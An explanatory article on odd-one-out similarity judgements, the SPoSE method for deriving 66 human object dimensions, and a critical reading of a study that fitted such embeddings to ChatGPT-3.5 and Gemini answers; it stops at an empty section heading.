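# Odd-one-out judgements by large language models compared with human concept dimensions

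## The odd-one-out task and the 66 human dimensions

Psychologists use the odd-one-out task to measure how similar things seem to people. A participant sees three items (a triplet), such as a strawberry, a banana and a fire engine, and picks the one least similar to the other two. A single answer carries little information, but with a few million answers about a broad range of objects, researchers can fit a statistical model to identify which properties people rely on when they compare things, and how much of each property each object has.

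The result is an embedding, a table that gives each object a list of numbers. Each column is a dimension, and most dimensions in the embeddings discussed here are easy to name because the objects that score highest on them are, for example, all food or all red. The human embedding usually used for comparison has 66 dimensions and covers 1,854 everyday objects.

Since 2023, researchers have put the same kind of question to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of these models accept only text, while multimodal models also accept images. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) put all 4.7 million of the human trials to one model of each kind, fitted an embedding to the answers and compared it with the human one. Such a comparison depends on the choices psychologists made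 when they built the human embedding.

### Why three objects

The odd-one-out task uses three objects because the third gives people a context for judging how similar the other two are. Asking people to rate the similarity of two objects from one to seven would be a more obvious method, but it lacks that context, and people use rating scales differently. *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the fitting method described below, uses a tomato as an example. When the other objects are milk and a table, the tomato probably goes with the milk, since both are food. If wine replaces the table, the milk may well go with the wine instead. When the other objects are a lipstick and a rock, the tomato could go with the lipstick because both are red, or with the rock because people can throw both.

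The third object sets the context in which a person compares the other two. Zheng and colleagues treat these contexts as a stand-in for the many situations in which someone might encounter or use an object. If each pair of objects appears with enough different third objects, the effects of individual contexts average out, leaving a general similarity between the two.

Picking the odd one out of three items amounts to picking the most similar pair, and the mathematics is written in terms of pairs. In a variant called the anchored triplet task, the respondent is given one of the three items as a reference and picks which of the other two is more similar to it. Only two pairs are then possible answers, so guessing succeeds half the time instead of a third.

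The instructions in the main human studies told participants to focus on the object in each picture, but not what should make an object odd. The answers therefore reflect what people find salient when they are given no criterion. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* (2026) instead used explicit criteria with 190 objects: participants judged by appearance, by meaning, or by the settings in which objects occur together. This is a good way to separate kinds of similarity, but it cannot show which kind people use unprompted.

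### The human data

The objects come from THINGS, a database of 1,854 object concepts with at least twelve photographs each. Its compilers aimed to cover the things that have a name in American English and can be pictured, including substances such as sand and body parts such as the eye. For the odd-one-out task, the experimenters chose one photograph per concept and showed it without a caption.

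The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, far too many to collect judgements on all of them. Zheng and colleagues analysed the first round of data, which contained 1.45 million randomly chosen triplets. *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments* (Hebart, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) presented the resulting 49 dimensions to a broad audience of psychologists. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) released a much bigger set, for which workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk had made 5,517,400 choices. They earned ten cents per twenty trials and took a median of 2.8 seconds per choice.

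Workers were paid by the trial, which can encourage careless answers, and the researchers discarded 818,240 trials, almost 15% of the total. They excluded workers who repeatedly answered too fast to have considered the pictures carefully, whose answers were too repetitive, or who gave more than three different ages. That left 4,699,160 valid trials from 12,340 people. These covered only 0.44% of the possible triplets, but the researchers chose the triplets so that every pair of objects appeared at least once, and about eight times on average.

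The larger dataset raised the number of dimensions from 49 to 66, close to what the researchers had predicted. They had fitted embeddings to growing portions of the first dataset and extrapolated the rise in the number of dimensions. From this they predicted about 66.5 dimensions at 4.5 to 5 million trials and a plateau at 67.5, with a 95% interval from 62 to 75. Many of the 66 closely resemble dimensions from the original 49. Some came from splitting an older dimension that had mixed two things, such as plant-related and green, and others are more specific, such as dessert where there had been only food.

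The embeddings from the smaller and larger datasets predicted people's choices on held-out trials about equally well, with accuracies of 64.6% and 64.1%. The larger dataset did improve finer distinctions. Hebart and colleagues compared both embeddings with eight existing sets of similarity ratings, each within a single category such as animals, furniture or vegetables. The 66-dimensional embedding matched seven of the sets better than the 49-dimensional one did, though the average improvement in correlation was only 0.04.

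People made these judgements on photographs, which matters a great deal when comparing them with language models. A photograph of a banana shows its colour and shape, which somebody reading the word might not think of. If a text-only model reads "banana" and judges differently from people who saw one, some of the difference could come from using words instead of pictures, not from the model. *Comparing the Multidimensional Mental Representations of Object Images and Object Nouns* addresses this by comparing over 1.3 million odd-one-out judgements on the nouns alone with the 49 dimensions from pictures.

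### From choices to dimensions

Zheng and colleagues' method, Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding (SPoSE), begins with a table of random numbers that has one row per object and 90 columns, more than the data are likely to support. The columns have no meaning at first. The numbers can never fall below zero.

To get the similarity S of two objects, one multiplies their numbers column by column and adds up the products, an operation mathematicians call the inner product. Writing x(i,1) for the number of object i in column 1,

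S(i,j) = x(i,1)·x(j,1) + x(i,2)·x(j,2) + … + x(i,90)·x(j,90)

A column contributes to the similarity only if both objects have something in it. A softmax then turns the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities: raise the number e to the power of each similarity and divide by the sum of the three results. For objects i, j and k, the probability that a person puts i and j together and rejects k is

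P(i and j together) = exp S(i,j) / [exp S(i,j) + exp S(i,k) + exp S(j,k)]

In a toy example with three columns (red, food, vehicle) and invented weights, the strawberry is (1.0, 1.5, 0), the fire engine (1.2, 0, 1.6) and the banana (0, 1.6, 0). Strawberry and banana share food, so their similarity is 1.5 × 1.6 = 2.4. Strawberry and fire engine share red, so theirs is 1.0 × 1.2 = 1.2. Fire engine and banana share no columns, so their similarity is 0. The exponentials of these similarities are about 11.0, 3.3 and 1, which sum to 15.3. The fire engine is therefore the odd one out with probability 11.0/15.3, or about 0.72, the banana with probability 0.22 and the strawberry with probability 0.07.

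The next two examples keep the strawberry and the fire engine but change the third object to either a bicycle, with weights (0, 0, 1.5), or a grey pebble, with weights (0, 0, 0).

| Third object | Most likely odd one out | Its probability | Probability that strawberry and fire engine go together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | Fire engine | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Bicycle | Strawberry | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Pebble | Pebble | 0.62 | 0.62 |

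The inner product of strawberry and fire engine is 1.2 in every row. The probability that they are chosen as the most similar pair nearly triples when the third object is a pebble, because no other pair then shares a category that could outweigh their shared redness.

Fitting the model means adjusting the weights in the table so that its probabilities better match people's answers. For each trial, the computer calculates a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the table assigned to the pair the person chose. The loss is 0.33 if someone rejects the fire engine in the first triplet and 2.73 if they reject the strawberry, and the higher loss leads to a larger adjustment. An optimisation routine goes through the training trials repeatedly, adjusting the weights to lower the total loss.

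The total also includes a penalty proportional to the sum of all the numbers in the table. A weight stays clearly above zero only if it improves the predictions by more than it adds to the penalty, so most weights end up at or near zero. The researchers chose the penalty strength that gave the best predictions on trials they had kept out of the fitting. In the 2019 embedding, the median object had non-zero weights on 14 of the 49 dimensions, with a range of 3 to 29.

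The same penalty also reduces the number of columns. Suppose two columns are duplicates and an object has weight 1 in both. Merging them into one column with weight 1.41 (the square root of 2) leaves all inner products unchanged, but the penalty on that object drops from 2 to 1.41. A penalty on squared weights would be 2 in both cases, so it would not favour merging. The weights in surplus columns therefore shrink towards zero, and the researchers delete those columns. In the 2023 study, they deleted any column in which all 1,854 objects had weights below 0.1.

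Since the table starts from random numbers, two runs on the same data give slightly different results. Zheng and colleagues repeated their fit eleven times and got between 47 and 50 dimensions, of which about 39 had a close counterpart (a correlation of 0.8 or higher) in any other run. Hebart and colleagues ran the 2023 fit 72 times, measured how well the dimensions of each run reappeared in the other 71, and kept the most reproducible run, which is the 66-dimensional human embedding.

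### Why the dimensions have names, and what the method assumes

The procedure uses no words, so the dimensions are named afterwards, when someone looks at the objects with the highest weights in a column and says what they have in common. One of the study's authors named the 66 dimensions. He had also labelled the earlier 49, and participants' labels for those mostly agreed with his. The labels Du and colleagues list for the human embedding include animal-related, fluid-related, red, tubular and disgusting, so the dimensions cover kinds of thing, materials, looks and feelings.

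The dimensions can be named in large part because of the two constraints, the ban on negative numbers and the penalty on large sums. Without them, one could rotate the table's axes in any direction without changing the inner products or the predictions. There would be no reason to prefer an axis for food over an axis for some blend of food, redness and things found in garages. The constraints rule out nearly all of those rotations. The ban on negative numbers also means that objects become similar only by sharing something. If negative weights were possible, a hammer and a cloud could each have −2 on food and so count as alike because neither is edible, which would make the column much harder to interpret. With non-negative weights, zero means that the property does not apply.

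Some evidence suggests that the names are more than after-the-fact interpretations. According to *How the mind sees the world*, a 2020 commentary on the 49-dimension study, participants rated single objects along the model's dimensions. The researchers had explained each dimension only by showing pictures with high and low values on it. The ratings predicted how similar people found pairs of the objects, so people could pick up a dimension from examples and apply it.

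SPoSE still makes strong assumptions. It gives each object one fixed row of numbers, and context affects the choice only through competition between pairs. If people attend more to colour when two of the three objects are red, the formula can't represent that. It also adds up similarity across dimensions, with no interactions between them. Zheng and colleagues tried using distances between objects instead of inner products and got slightly worse predictions, which mildly supports their choice of inner products.

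Zheng and colleagues also assumed that everybody shares one embedding. They pooled all the answers and did not try to separate one person's inconsistency from differences between people. The participants were mostly American crowd workers, and a chef would presumably judge similarities between foods differently.

Gauthaman (2025) re-examined whether a few dozen dimensions are enough to describe the human judgements, using a spectral analysis that measures how variation spreads across dimensions. Brain research motivated this analysis, because variation in visual cortex appears to spread over thousands of dimensions, each weaker than the last. SPoSE cannot easily settle whether behaviour has a similar long tail, because its penalty and pruning would remove weak dimensions even if they were real. The plateau near 67 dimensions is therefore best read as a limit on what SPoSE can extract from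 this task.

The dimensions also depend on the choice of objects, because a dimension can only appear if the pictures vary along it. *Core dimensions of human material perception* (2025) uses the same general approach with 600 photographs of materials and 1.8 million judgements, and finds 36 dimensions, with labels such as "green" and "repetitive".

### Other ways to fit the same choices

Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022) developed VICE (Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings) to replace the parts of SPoSE they considered arbitrary. VICE keeps the inner products and the softmax but estimates an average and an uncertainty for every weight instead of a single number. It replaces the hand-picked cut-off with a rule that keeps a dimension if more than five objects have a weight on it that is above zero with at least 95% confidence. It also swaps the penalty for a "spike-and-slab"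 prior, which assumes that weights come from a mixture of a narrow peak at zero and a broad spread of larger values. This prior mostly leaves large, well-supported weights alone, whereas the SPoSE penalty shrinks them along with the useless ones.

On the 1.5 million trials of the first dataset, the two methods predicted human choices equally well, at 63.8% for VICE and 63.7% for SPoSE. VICE used 44 dimensions on average, and SPoSE, refitted by the same team, used 52. The VICE dimensions also recurred more reliably between runs (87% against 81%), and VICE predicted choices clearly better when only 5% or 10% of the data were available. With the original 49, that makes three different totals from essentially the same answers. All of these fits recover real structure in the data, but the exact number 66 depends on the dataset, algorithm and threshold, so whether a language model yields 60 dimensions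 or 70 should matter little.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) describe a newer method in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*. It starts from a finished table of similarities between pairs and looks for non-negative weights whose inner products reproduce the table. The similarities can come from human choices, brain recordings or the internal activity of a neural network. If some entries are missing, the algorithm fits only the known ones. To choose the number of dimensions, the researchers hide some of the known entries and see how many dimensions predict them best. Ordinal embedding methods also place objects in a space so that distances reproduce the choices, but the axes of that space have no meaning of their own.

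### Similarity matrices

A similarity matrix is a table with one value for every pair of objects. In the THINGS work, the value for two objects is the probability that a person puts them together, averaged over all 1,852 possible third objects. If the banana, the bicycle and the pebble were the only other objects, the value for strawberry and fire engine would be the average of 0.22, 0.22 and 0.62, which is 0.35. The three probabilities in each triplet sum to one, so the average over all pairs in such a matrix is always one third, and 0.35 would be close to average.

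Counting answers could not produce the full matrix, because it has 1.7 million pairs and people saw each pair with only about eight of the 1,852 possible third items. The embedding estimates the rest by predicting choices for the combinations that people did not judge.

Zheng and colleagues tested these predictions on a small scale. They picked 48 objects, each from a different category, and collected answers for all 17,296 triplets among them. They then refitted SPoSE without any trial that contained two or more of the 48, so the model had to infer how similar two of these objects were from how each compared with objects outside the set. The predicted similarities correlated with the measured ones at 0.90. Word vectors computed from text statistics, of the type common before large language models, reached 0.39 at best. On triplets drawn from all 1,854 objects, word vectors of this type predicted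 at most 49% of choices, compared with 64% for SPoSE.

SPoSE had much less of an advantage on other tasks. It sorted objects into 23 categories exactly as well as the best word vectors, using 49 numbers per object instead of 300. It was slightly worse than the best text-based method at predicting how typical an object is of its category. Text evidently held plenty of information about an object's category, but was worse at reproducing how people weigh one similarity against another.

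### The noise ceiling

An accuracy of 64% is better than it sounds, because people disagree with each other and no predictor can match all of their answers. In the toy triplet, 72% of people pick the fire engine as the odd one out, so the best possible predictor always answers "fire engine" and is right 72% of the time. This maximum accuracy is called the noise ceiling. Researchers estimate the ceiling for the whole task by giving the same thousand or so triplets to many people, finding the share who gave the most popular answer to each triplet, and averaging these shares.

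The ceiling is higher than the rate at which two people agree. If two participants each draw their answer from the probabilities 0.72, 0.22 and 0.07, they give the same answer 57% of the time. So a predictor close to the ceiling does better than one that copies the answer of a randomly chosen person.

Hebart and colleagues (2023) put the human ceiling at 68.7%, while Du and colleagues, using the same human dataset, put it at 67.2%. Du and colleagues do not compare their figure with the earlier one, so any explanation is partly inference, but ordinary causes could account for the 1.5-point gap.

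The choice of triplets may be the biggest reason for the difference between 67.2% and 68.7%. The 2023 study has three separate sets of 1,000 repeated triplets, which gave ceilings of 68.91%, 68.74% and 67.67%, so changing the set alone can shift the ceiling by more than a percentage point. Each of these values, like the 67.2%, has a margin of about one percentage point either way, and the margins around 67.2% and 68.7% overlap.

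Data cleaning probably plays a part too. In 2019, Zheng and colleagues reported a ceiling of 67.3%, based on the 614 triplets that still had at least 20 answers after they removed suspect participants. By 2023 the team had partly revised its exclusion rules and put the ceiling for the original repeated set at 68.9%. The number of answers per triplet matters because, as Hebart and colleagues acknowledge, the method slightly overestimates the ceiling by always counting whichever answer happened to be most popular in the sample. The overestimate is larger when triplets have fewer answers, and with only one answer per triplet the ceiling would be 100%.

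The discrepancy is harmless for most purposes. The human embedding reaches 95% of the best possible accuracy if the ceiling is 67.2%, and 93% if it is 68.7%. Both percentages somewhat overstate its performance, because guessing already gets a third of the answers right. Measured from chance, the embedding covers about 91% of the distance to the lower ceiling and 87% of the distance to the higher one. But a difference of two or three points between a person-based figure and a model-based one means little unless both are known to use the same kind of ceiling.

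Hebart and colleagues also gave some people the same triplet twice within a session, which produced a ceiling of 86.3%, compared with 68% when participants are pooled. The higher figure is an upper bound, since only 16 to 20 other trials separated the two showings and some people will have remembered their first answer. Still, the gap is large, and a good part of it presumably reflects stable differences between individuals. The 66 dimensions describe the group as a whole, and few of its members may weigh them all in the same way.

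### Fit and agreement

Comparisons of language models with people use two measures that are easy to confuse. Fit is how well an embedding predicts the choices of the system it came from. Human-model agreement is how closely a model's choices, similarity matrix or dimensions match those of people. Du and colleagues measure fit by testing each embedding on held-out choices by the same system, and agreement by correlating the similarity matrices of models and people for 48 objects.

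High fit shows only that a system answers systematically. A program that always chose the largest object as the odd one out would be easy to fit but would agree with people mostly by accident.

The toy example shows how the two can differ in a less contrived case. Suppose a system has no "red" column but otherwise uses the same weights as people. Strawberry and banana still have a similarity of 2.4, and the other two pairs have 0. The system rejects the fire engine with probability 0.85, compared with 0.72 for people. An embedding would therefore predict the system's answers to this triplet better than it predicts people's, and the system's most likely answer is the same as theirs. The missing column becomes apparent only in the triplet with the pebble. People reject the pebble 62% of the time because the other two objects are red, while the system can only guess.

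Most randomly drawn triplets offer some resemblance stronger than colour, so a model without a colour dimension can still agree with humans on nearly as many choices. Comparing whole similarity matrices can also fail to reveal a missing dimension. Mahner and colleagues simulated similarity data from known dimensions and tested for each dimension by comparing complete matrices, as is standard practice. This often missed dimensions that contributed little to the total variation, and they found such dimensions far more reliably after splitting the matrix into its components. A model's matrix can therefore correlate highly with the human one even if the model lacks several human dimensions, and detecting those gaps requires comparing the dimensions themselves.

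A model's score is harder to interpret when researchers first adjust the model's features to fit human answers and then report how well the adjusted version predicts them. Avitan and Golan (2025) examined this practice in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation: When the Best-Fitting Model Isn't the Right One*, using twenty vision models and 4.5 million of the THINGS judgements. In this model-recovery study, they generated answers from a known model and checked whether the usual comparison picked that model as the best. A flexible enough adjustment can bring a model's predictions close to human choices even if its original features were organised quite differently, so the resulting score is weaker evidence of agreement than the same score from a model that answered the question directly.

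## The full-scale experiment with ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision

Du and colleagues gave two commercial models all 4.7 million triplets that people had judged. OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5 accepts only text, while Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 also accepts images. The study appeared as a preprint in July 2024 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

The team worked from the models' answers mainly because companies keep the internals of such models closed. Psychologists are in much the same position, since they have to infer from people's choices how they represent objects.

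### Putting the human trials to the models

ChatGPT-3.5 could not process the photographs, so the researchers gave it each object's name followed by a short definition. The definition of an alpaca was "domesticated llama with long silky fleece", and that of a jug was "a large bottle with a narrow mouth". In the prompt, the researchers listed the three objects, asked which was the odd one out, and told the model to answer first and then explain in detail.

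Gemini received the three photographs side by side, at 512 by 512 pixels, with a longer prompt that resembled the instructions for human participants. It had to choose the image least similar to the other two, focusing on the object. It could otherwise use any strategy, and could make a best guess if it did not recognise something. It had to give its answer, then the location of the chosen object, then its reasons.

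Both prompts ask for the answer before the explanation. A language model generates each part of its reply from what came before, so the explanation can't influence the answer. The models therefore couldn't write out their reasoning before choosing, which makes their answers a little more comparable to the quick judgements of crowd workers. Putting the choice first also makes the replies easier to parse. For Gemini, the location gives a second way to identify the chosen picture, which presumably helps when the model misnames the object, for example by calling an alpaca a llama.

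Gemini refused some trials, citing sensitive content in the photographs. Du and colleagues say they handled these with "a method akin to image replacement", which presumably means showing a different photograph of the same object. People and the model therefore judged slightly different pictures on those trials. The effect on the whole dataset is probably small, but refusals are likely to cluster on certain objects, such as body parts or weapons, so they could affect a few dimensions more than the rest.

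### How well the embeddings fit

The researchers fitted an embedding to each model's answers with SPoSE, starting from 100 random columns and tuning the penalty separately for each model. The table compares the results with those for the human embedding. The fourth row is calculated from the first two, using one third as the chance level.

| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
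| Held-out choices predicted correctly | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Accuracy as a share of the ceiling | 87.1% | 85.9% | 95.4% |
| Share of the distance from chance to ceiling | 74% | 74% | 91% |
| Correlation between predicted and measured similarities, 48 objects | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Objects assigned to the right category | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |

The first five rows show fit, not agreement between humans and models. An embedding fitted to Gemini's answers predicted 63.4% of Gemini's other answers. This is close to the human figure of 64.1%, but that doesn't show that Gemini and people made similar choices.

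Du and colleagues sometimes blur this distinction in their 2024 preprint. In the discussion, they cite Gemini's 85.9% as a sign that combining vision and language produces more human-like representations than language alone. But that percentage does not involve people, and the text-only model scored slightly higher on it. In the results section, they list the three accuracies and add in the same sentence that GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, performed better in a preliminary test. That test measured how often GPT-4 agreed with people, which is a different quantity from the three accuracies.

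With chance as the baseline, the embeddings capture about three quarters of what is predictable in the models' answers and 91% of what is predictable in people's. If the ceilings are right, the 66 dimensions therefore do not capture quite a lot of the regularity in the models' choices. Some of it could come from things the SPoSE formula cannot represent, such as the wording of a definition or the order of the objects.

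The 48-object check repeats Zheng and colleagues' test of the human embedding on the models. It compares the similarities an embedding predicts with those measured directly from answers to every possible triplet of 48 objects. ChatGPT-3.5's correlation of 0.71 means that its embedding explains about half of the variation in its measured similarities (0.71 squared is 0.50). The share is 72% for Gemini and 81% for people, so ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions summarise its behaviour less accurately than the human dimensions summarise people's behaviour.

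Du and colleagues also tested how many dimensions the embeddings need for each object. They set each object's weights to zero one after another, starting with the lowest, and measured how the predictions changed. For ChatGPT-3.5, three dimensions per object kept 95% of the performance and eight kept 99%. The corresponding numbers were two and ten for Gemini, and seven and thirteen for people. People's choices thus seem to draw on a wider mix of properties, whereas a few strong dimensions per object account for most of what can be predicted about the models' choices.

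### The noise ceiling at near-zero temperature

The researchers estimated each model's noise ceiling by presenting it with 1,000 randomly chosen triplets 25 times each and measuring how consistent its answers were. ChatGPT-3.5's noise ceiling was 65.1%, which is unexpectedly low for a temperature setting of 0.01.

Temperature controls how much randomness there is in a model's choice of words. At temperature 1, the model picks each possible next word with the probability it has calculated. At any other temperature T, it first raises each probability to the power of 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At a temperature of 0.01, the power is 100, so if a model gave the fire engine a probability of 40% and the strawberry 35%, the fire engine would become more than 600,000 times as likely. The model should therefore give the same answer almost every time, and the ceiling should be close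 to 100%.

For a triplet to split 65 to 35 at this temperature, the two leading answers would need almost identical probabilities, such as 50.15% and 49.85%. Some triplets may be that finely balanced, but surely not the typical one. An average of 65.1% could also come from a mixture of stable and unstable triplets, but at most 48% of the triplets can have had the same answer every time, because the most popular of three answers always gets at least a third of the votes. For Gemini, the limit is 61%. Both limits assume that the researchers calculated the ceiling in the same way as for people, from the share of the most popular answer.

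The supplement does not explain these low ceilings. The order of the objects may have changed between repetitions. Du and colleagues say they used the same prompt each time, but they could mean the same template with the objects in a new order. If a model tends to pick the first or last object, its answers would then vary a lot even at zero temperature.

The model may also have changed. The paper identifies GPT-4 by a dated version, gpt-4-0314, but ChatGPT-3.5 only as gpt-3.5-turbo, a name OpenAI used for successive versions. Commercial services can also return different answers to identical requests because of tiny numerical differences between runs, though this should matter only when choices are nearly tied. Errors in extracting the choice from the reply would add variation too. The team has released its code and the models' answers. If the release includes the object order and date of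 each trial, sorting the repeated trials by them would show which of these explanations is right.

If object order causes the variation, and the order in the main trials was also arbitrary, the held-out choices contain the same noise. The ceiling is then appropriate, and the embedding for ChatGPT-3.5 does reach 87% of the best possible accuracy. If the answers varied for a reason that did not affect the main trials, the true ceiling is higher and the embedding reaches a smaller share of it, which would be only 57% with a ceiling of 100%.

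The human and model ceilings also measure different things. The human ceiling of 67.2% mostly reflects how far different people agree on the same triplet, whereas the model ceilings come from asking one system repeatedly. A closer human counterpart is the 86.3% that Hebart and colleagues found when they showed the same person a triplet twice. Gemini's 73.8% is above the pooled human ceiling but well below this figure, so the table does not show that Gemini is more consistent than a person.

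### Why the models have 66 dimensions

Du and colleagues gave both model embeddings 66 dimensions to match the human embedding, so the shared number is not evidence that models and people organise objects along the same number of dimensions. The choice does little harm to the predictions. When the researchers varied the number of dimensions, the match with the measured similarities among 48 objects levelled off at around 60 for both models and for people, and dimensions beyond the 66th added very little.

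The team did not fix the number of dimensions at 66 when it analysed other systems. SimCLR, a network trained only on images, ended up with 32. That number isn't directly comparable, because SimCLR's penalty was 0.007, compared with 0.004 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 0.0035 for Gemini, and a stronger penalty tends to remove more dimensions.

The preprint and the revised paper differ on how Du and colleagues chose the 66 dimensions. In both accounts, they fitted SPoSE repeatedly from different random numbers and removed near-duplicates by keeping only one of any group of dimensions that correlated above 0.4. According to the 2024 preprint, they then kept the 66 most reproducible dimensions, but according to the revised version, they kept the 66 with the largest summed weights across objects.

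The team measured each dimension's stability by correlating it with its best match in each of 20 further runs and averaging the correlations. For ChatGPT-3.5, all 66 dimensions scored above 0.51, and 37 scored above 0.90. Gemini's dimensions were less stable. Only 31 scored above 0.80, and one, which the researchers labelled "coarse pattern/many things", scored 0.22. If the team selected dimensions for their reproducibility, high scores are partly a result of that selection. The dimension that scored 0.22 would also have been included only because no more reproducible ones were left, which would suggest that Gemini's answers support fewer than 66 stable dimensions.

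Every rerun used the same answers, so a high stability score shows that SPoSE finds the same dimension regardless of its random starting point. It does not show that the dimension would reappear if ChatGPT-3.5 answered the triplets again with a different prompt.

Another difference is that the human embedding is a single complete run, whereas the preprint's procedure for the models pools dimensions from many runs and keeps one at random from each group of near-duplicates. Columns in the final table can therefore come from different runs, but SPoSE adjusts columns to work together only within a run. This could be one reason why the model embeddings fall further short of their ceilings than the human one does.

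To test whether SPoSE would produce nameable dimensions from almost any data, Du and colleagues gave each of the 1,854 objects a list of 1,000 random numbers, generated 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from those lists and fitted an embedding as before. The objects that scored highest on each of the resulting dimensions had nothing recognisable in common. This control makes it very likely that the nameable dimensions of ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini come from structure in their answers. It does not show whether that structure comes mainly from what the models learned in training or from information in the prompts.

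### Categories

The category test asks whether objects of the same kind end up near each other in the embedding. The researchers used 1,112 objects from 18 of the 27 categories in THINGS, including animals, tools, furniture and vehicles, and left out objects that belonged to more than one category. They removed one object at a time, averaged the 66 numbers of the remaining objects in each category, and assigned the removed object to the category with the nearest average. Chance was about 10%, which they estimated by shuffling the category labels. (The preprint gave 5.56%, or one in 18, which ignores that some categories are much larger than others.)

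ChatGPT-3.5 scored higher than Gemini here (83.4% against 78.3%), although its embedding predicted fewer held-out choices and matched the measured similarities less closely. The definitions in its prompt probably explain much of this advantage. They call an antelope a ruminant, a wolf a canine mammal and cilantro a herb, so they often supplied the category. Gemini had to infer the category from a photograph, where the colour, the background and the arrangement of the objects can also influence the judgement.

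High category scores are a weak sign of human-like organisation, because the older word vectors that Zheng and colleagues tested did as well on categories as the human embedding. Someone who knows that a wolf is an animal could still group it with either a sheep or a knife.

### Agreement with people

The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025) announced in *Multimodal LLMs Can Develop Human-like Object Concept Representations* that scientists had "confirmed" that such models can spontaneously develop human-like object concepts. The fit figures can't support that claim, and the category scores support it only weakly. The claim needs evidence from direct comparisons between models and people.

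For the main comparison of choices, Du and colleagues went back to the 48 objects. They built one similarity matrix from a model's answers and another from people's, without using any embedding, and correlated the two. They then corrected the correlation for noise. Random variation in the answers makes both matrices less precise, so the correlation between them would fall short of 1 even if the model and people had exactly the same underlying similarities. To estimate how much noise there was, the researchers split each system's data in half and correlated the two halves:

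corrected correlation = r(model, people) / √[r(model half 1, model half 2) × r(people half 1, people half 2)]

Suppose the raw correlation is 0.60, the two halves of the model's data correlate at 0.80, and the two halves of the human data correlate at 0.90. The square root of 0.80 × 0.90 is 0.85, so the corrected correlation is 0.60/0.85, or 0.71.

The formula probably overcorrects somewhat. A matrix built from half the data is noisier than one built from all of it, so the correlation between halves understates how reliable the full matrices are. The standard Spearman–Brown adjustment would raise the 0.80 and 0.90 in the example to 0.89 and 0.95, and the corrected correlation would then be 0.65. The overcorrection shrinks as the halves agree more closely, so the published formula favours noisy systems. The corrected correlation also describes averages over many triplets, so a model could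 score highly and still often disagree with a person about a particular triplet.

The paper shows the corrected correlations for ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini only as bars in a chart, without numbers. It gives raw correlations for two models whose internals are open to researchers. The matrix from the choices of Qwen2-VL, a multimodal model from Alibaba, had a correlation of 0.70 with the human matrix, and the matrix from Meta's text-only Llama 3.1 had a correlation of 0.51. These models evidently share a good deal with people, but the correlations correspond to only about 49% and 26% of the variation, so there could still be large systematic differences.

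The 48 objects also make the test fairly easy. They appear to be the ones Zheng and colleagues used, each from a different category. If so, the comparison can show whether a model relates broad categories, such as animals and food, as people do, but not whether it distinguishes between two animals or two tools as they do.

GPT-4 was too expensive to run in full, so Du and colleagues tested it on only 2,171 triplets and counted how often its choice matched the human one. They did the same for ChatGPT-3.5, drew 1,000 of the triplets at random five times for each comparison, and averaged the results. GPT-4 agreed with people more often than ChatGPT-3.5 did. The paper again shows the results as bars without numbers, and the error bars may be too narrow. Each of the five samples contains nearly half of the triplets, so the samples overlap heavily, and the spread between them does not capture the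 uncertainty from the choice of those 2,171 triplets. A percentage from that many triplets has a margin of error of about two points either way.

GPT-4's answers were also far too few to fit an embedding. If the triplets were spread evenly over the 1,854 objects, each object would appear only three or four times. The result suggests that a more capable text-only model can agree better with people, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4 has dimensions that ChatGPT-3.5 lacks or just answered more reliably along the same ones.

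Far more data is available for a direct comparison. ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini judged the same triplets as people, so anyone with the released answers could count how often each model chose the same object as a person did across all 4.7 million trials. The natural benchmark would be how often two people agree on the same triplet, since each human trial in the main dataset is one person's answer.

### Different inputs and a single prompt

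People saw photographs and ChatGPT-3.5 read definitions, so they were not really judging the same things. Definitions tend to give an object's category and use but often leave out its colour. The definition of cilantro, for instance, mentions herbs and seasoning but not green. If ChatGPT-3.5 neglects colour, the definitions could be the cause.

Du and colleagues examined this in their supplement by giving Llama 3.1 detailed descriptions of the photographs, written by the multimodal model LLaVA, instead of the definitions. They calculated similarities from the model's internal activity rather than its answers, and the correlation with the human matrix rose from 0.49 to 0.53. Dimensions related to colour and spatial arrangement also appeared, so the input does affect which dimensions a model seems to have. But most of the gap between Llama 3.1 and people remained. Either the descriptions missed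 much of what people notice in a photograph, or the same information had different weight in the model's judgements.

People's odd-one-out judgements on nouns alone would be a better comparison for ChatGPT-3.5 than their judgements on photographs, though still an imperfect one, because ChatGPT-3.5 received definitions as well as names. Gemini's results are easier to interpret because it received pictures and instructions much like those the human participants had.

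This also makes it difficult to attribute differences between ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini to vision. The models come from different companies, had different training, and received different prompts and inputs. Any of these could explain the higher prediction accuracy for Gemini. A cleaner test would give one multimodal model the same triplets, once as words and once as pictures, with the prompt otherwise unchanged.

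All the main results also depend on one prompt per model. In the preprint, Du and colleagues acknowledge that other wordings might produce different answers, but argue that they designed their prompts carefully and that the effect on their overall conclusions is negligible. An example in their supplement gives some reason for doubt, because telling ChatGPT-3.5 to focus on redness or colour changed its choice to the one people had made. That instruction is a much stronger intervention than a neutral rewording, but it shows that the model could use colour on that triplet and that the standard prompt had not led it to do so.

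Repeating all 4.7 million trials with a second prompt would have been expensive, but repeating the 48-object test would have taken only 17,296 questions per model. It would have shown whether rewording the prompt changes a model's similarity matrix only trivially or by as much as that matrix differs from the human one.

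## Which human dimensions the models share and which they lack

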